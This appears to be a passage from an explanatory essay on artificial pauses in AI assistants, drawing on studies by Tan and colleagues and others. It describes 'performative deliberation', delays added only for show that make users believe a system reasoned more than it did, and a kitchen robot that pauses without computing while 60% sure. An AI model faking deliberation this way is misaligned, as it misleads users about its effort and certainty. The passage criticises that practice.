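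A pause can mislead in a similar way. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the software held back text that the model had already begun to produce. Some people took the delay for thinking, but it did not change the response. The researchers suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow their responses, but warn that this could become "performative deliberation", a show of effort that leads people to believe the system has reasoned more than it has. They expect that novices may be more likely than experts to trust a slow answer too much.

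Designers can have honest reasons to add a pause. A few of Tan and colleagues' participants used the wait to plan their next request or reread the instructions, and the researchers cite earlier work in which short delays made people less likely to accept an AI's advice uncritically. Maehigashi and Yamada propose longer waits to reduce excessive trust. A designer can get these benefits openly by telling users what the pause is for and letting them skip it. But a pause deceives users if it improves their opinion of an answer only because they think the program is still working on it.

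Signs of activity during a real delay don't raise the same problem, because they show the user that a reply is on its way. In the virtual reality study, characters that said things like "Hmm, let's see..." and touched their chins seemed to respond faster at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds. A loading icon and sound had no clear effect. Neither approach clearly improved ratings of competence or people's willingness to talk to the character again, so making a wait feel shorter may not undo its other harms.

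An assistant that is unsure what the user wants has another reason not to pause just for show. If the kitchen robot usually pauses to gather evidence, users can reasonably take a long pause as a sign that it has become more certain which drink they want. If it is 60% sure and pauses without watching or computing anything, it will still fetch the wrong drink 40% of the time, and users who have learned to trust its pauses may be less likely to check.
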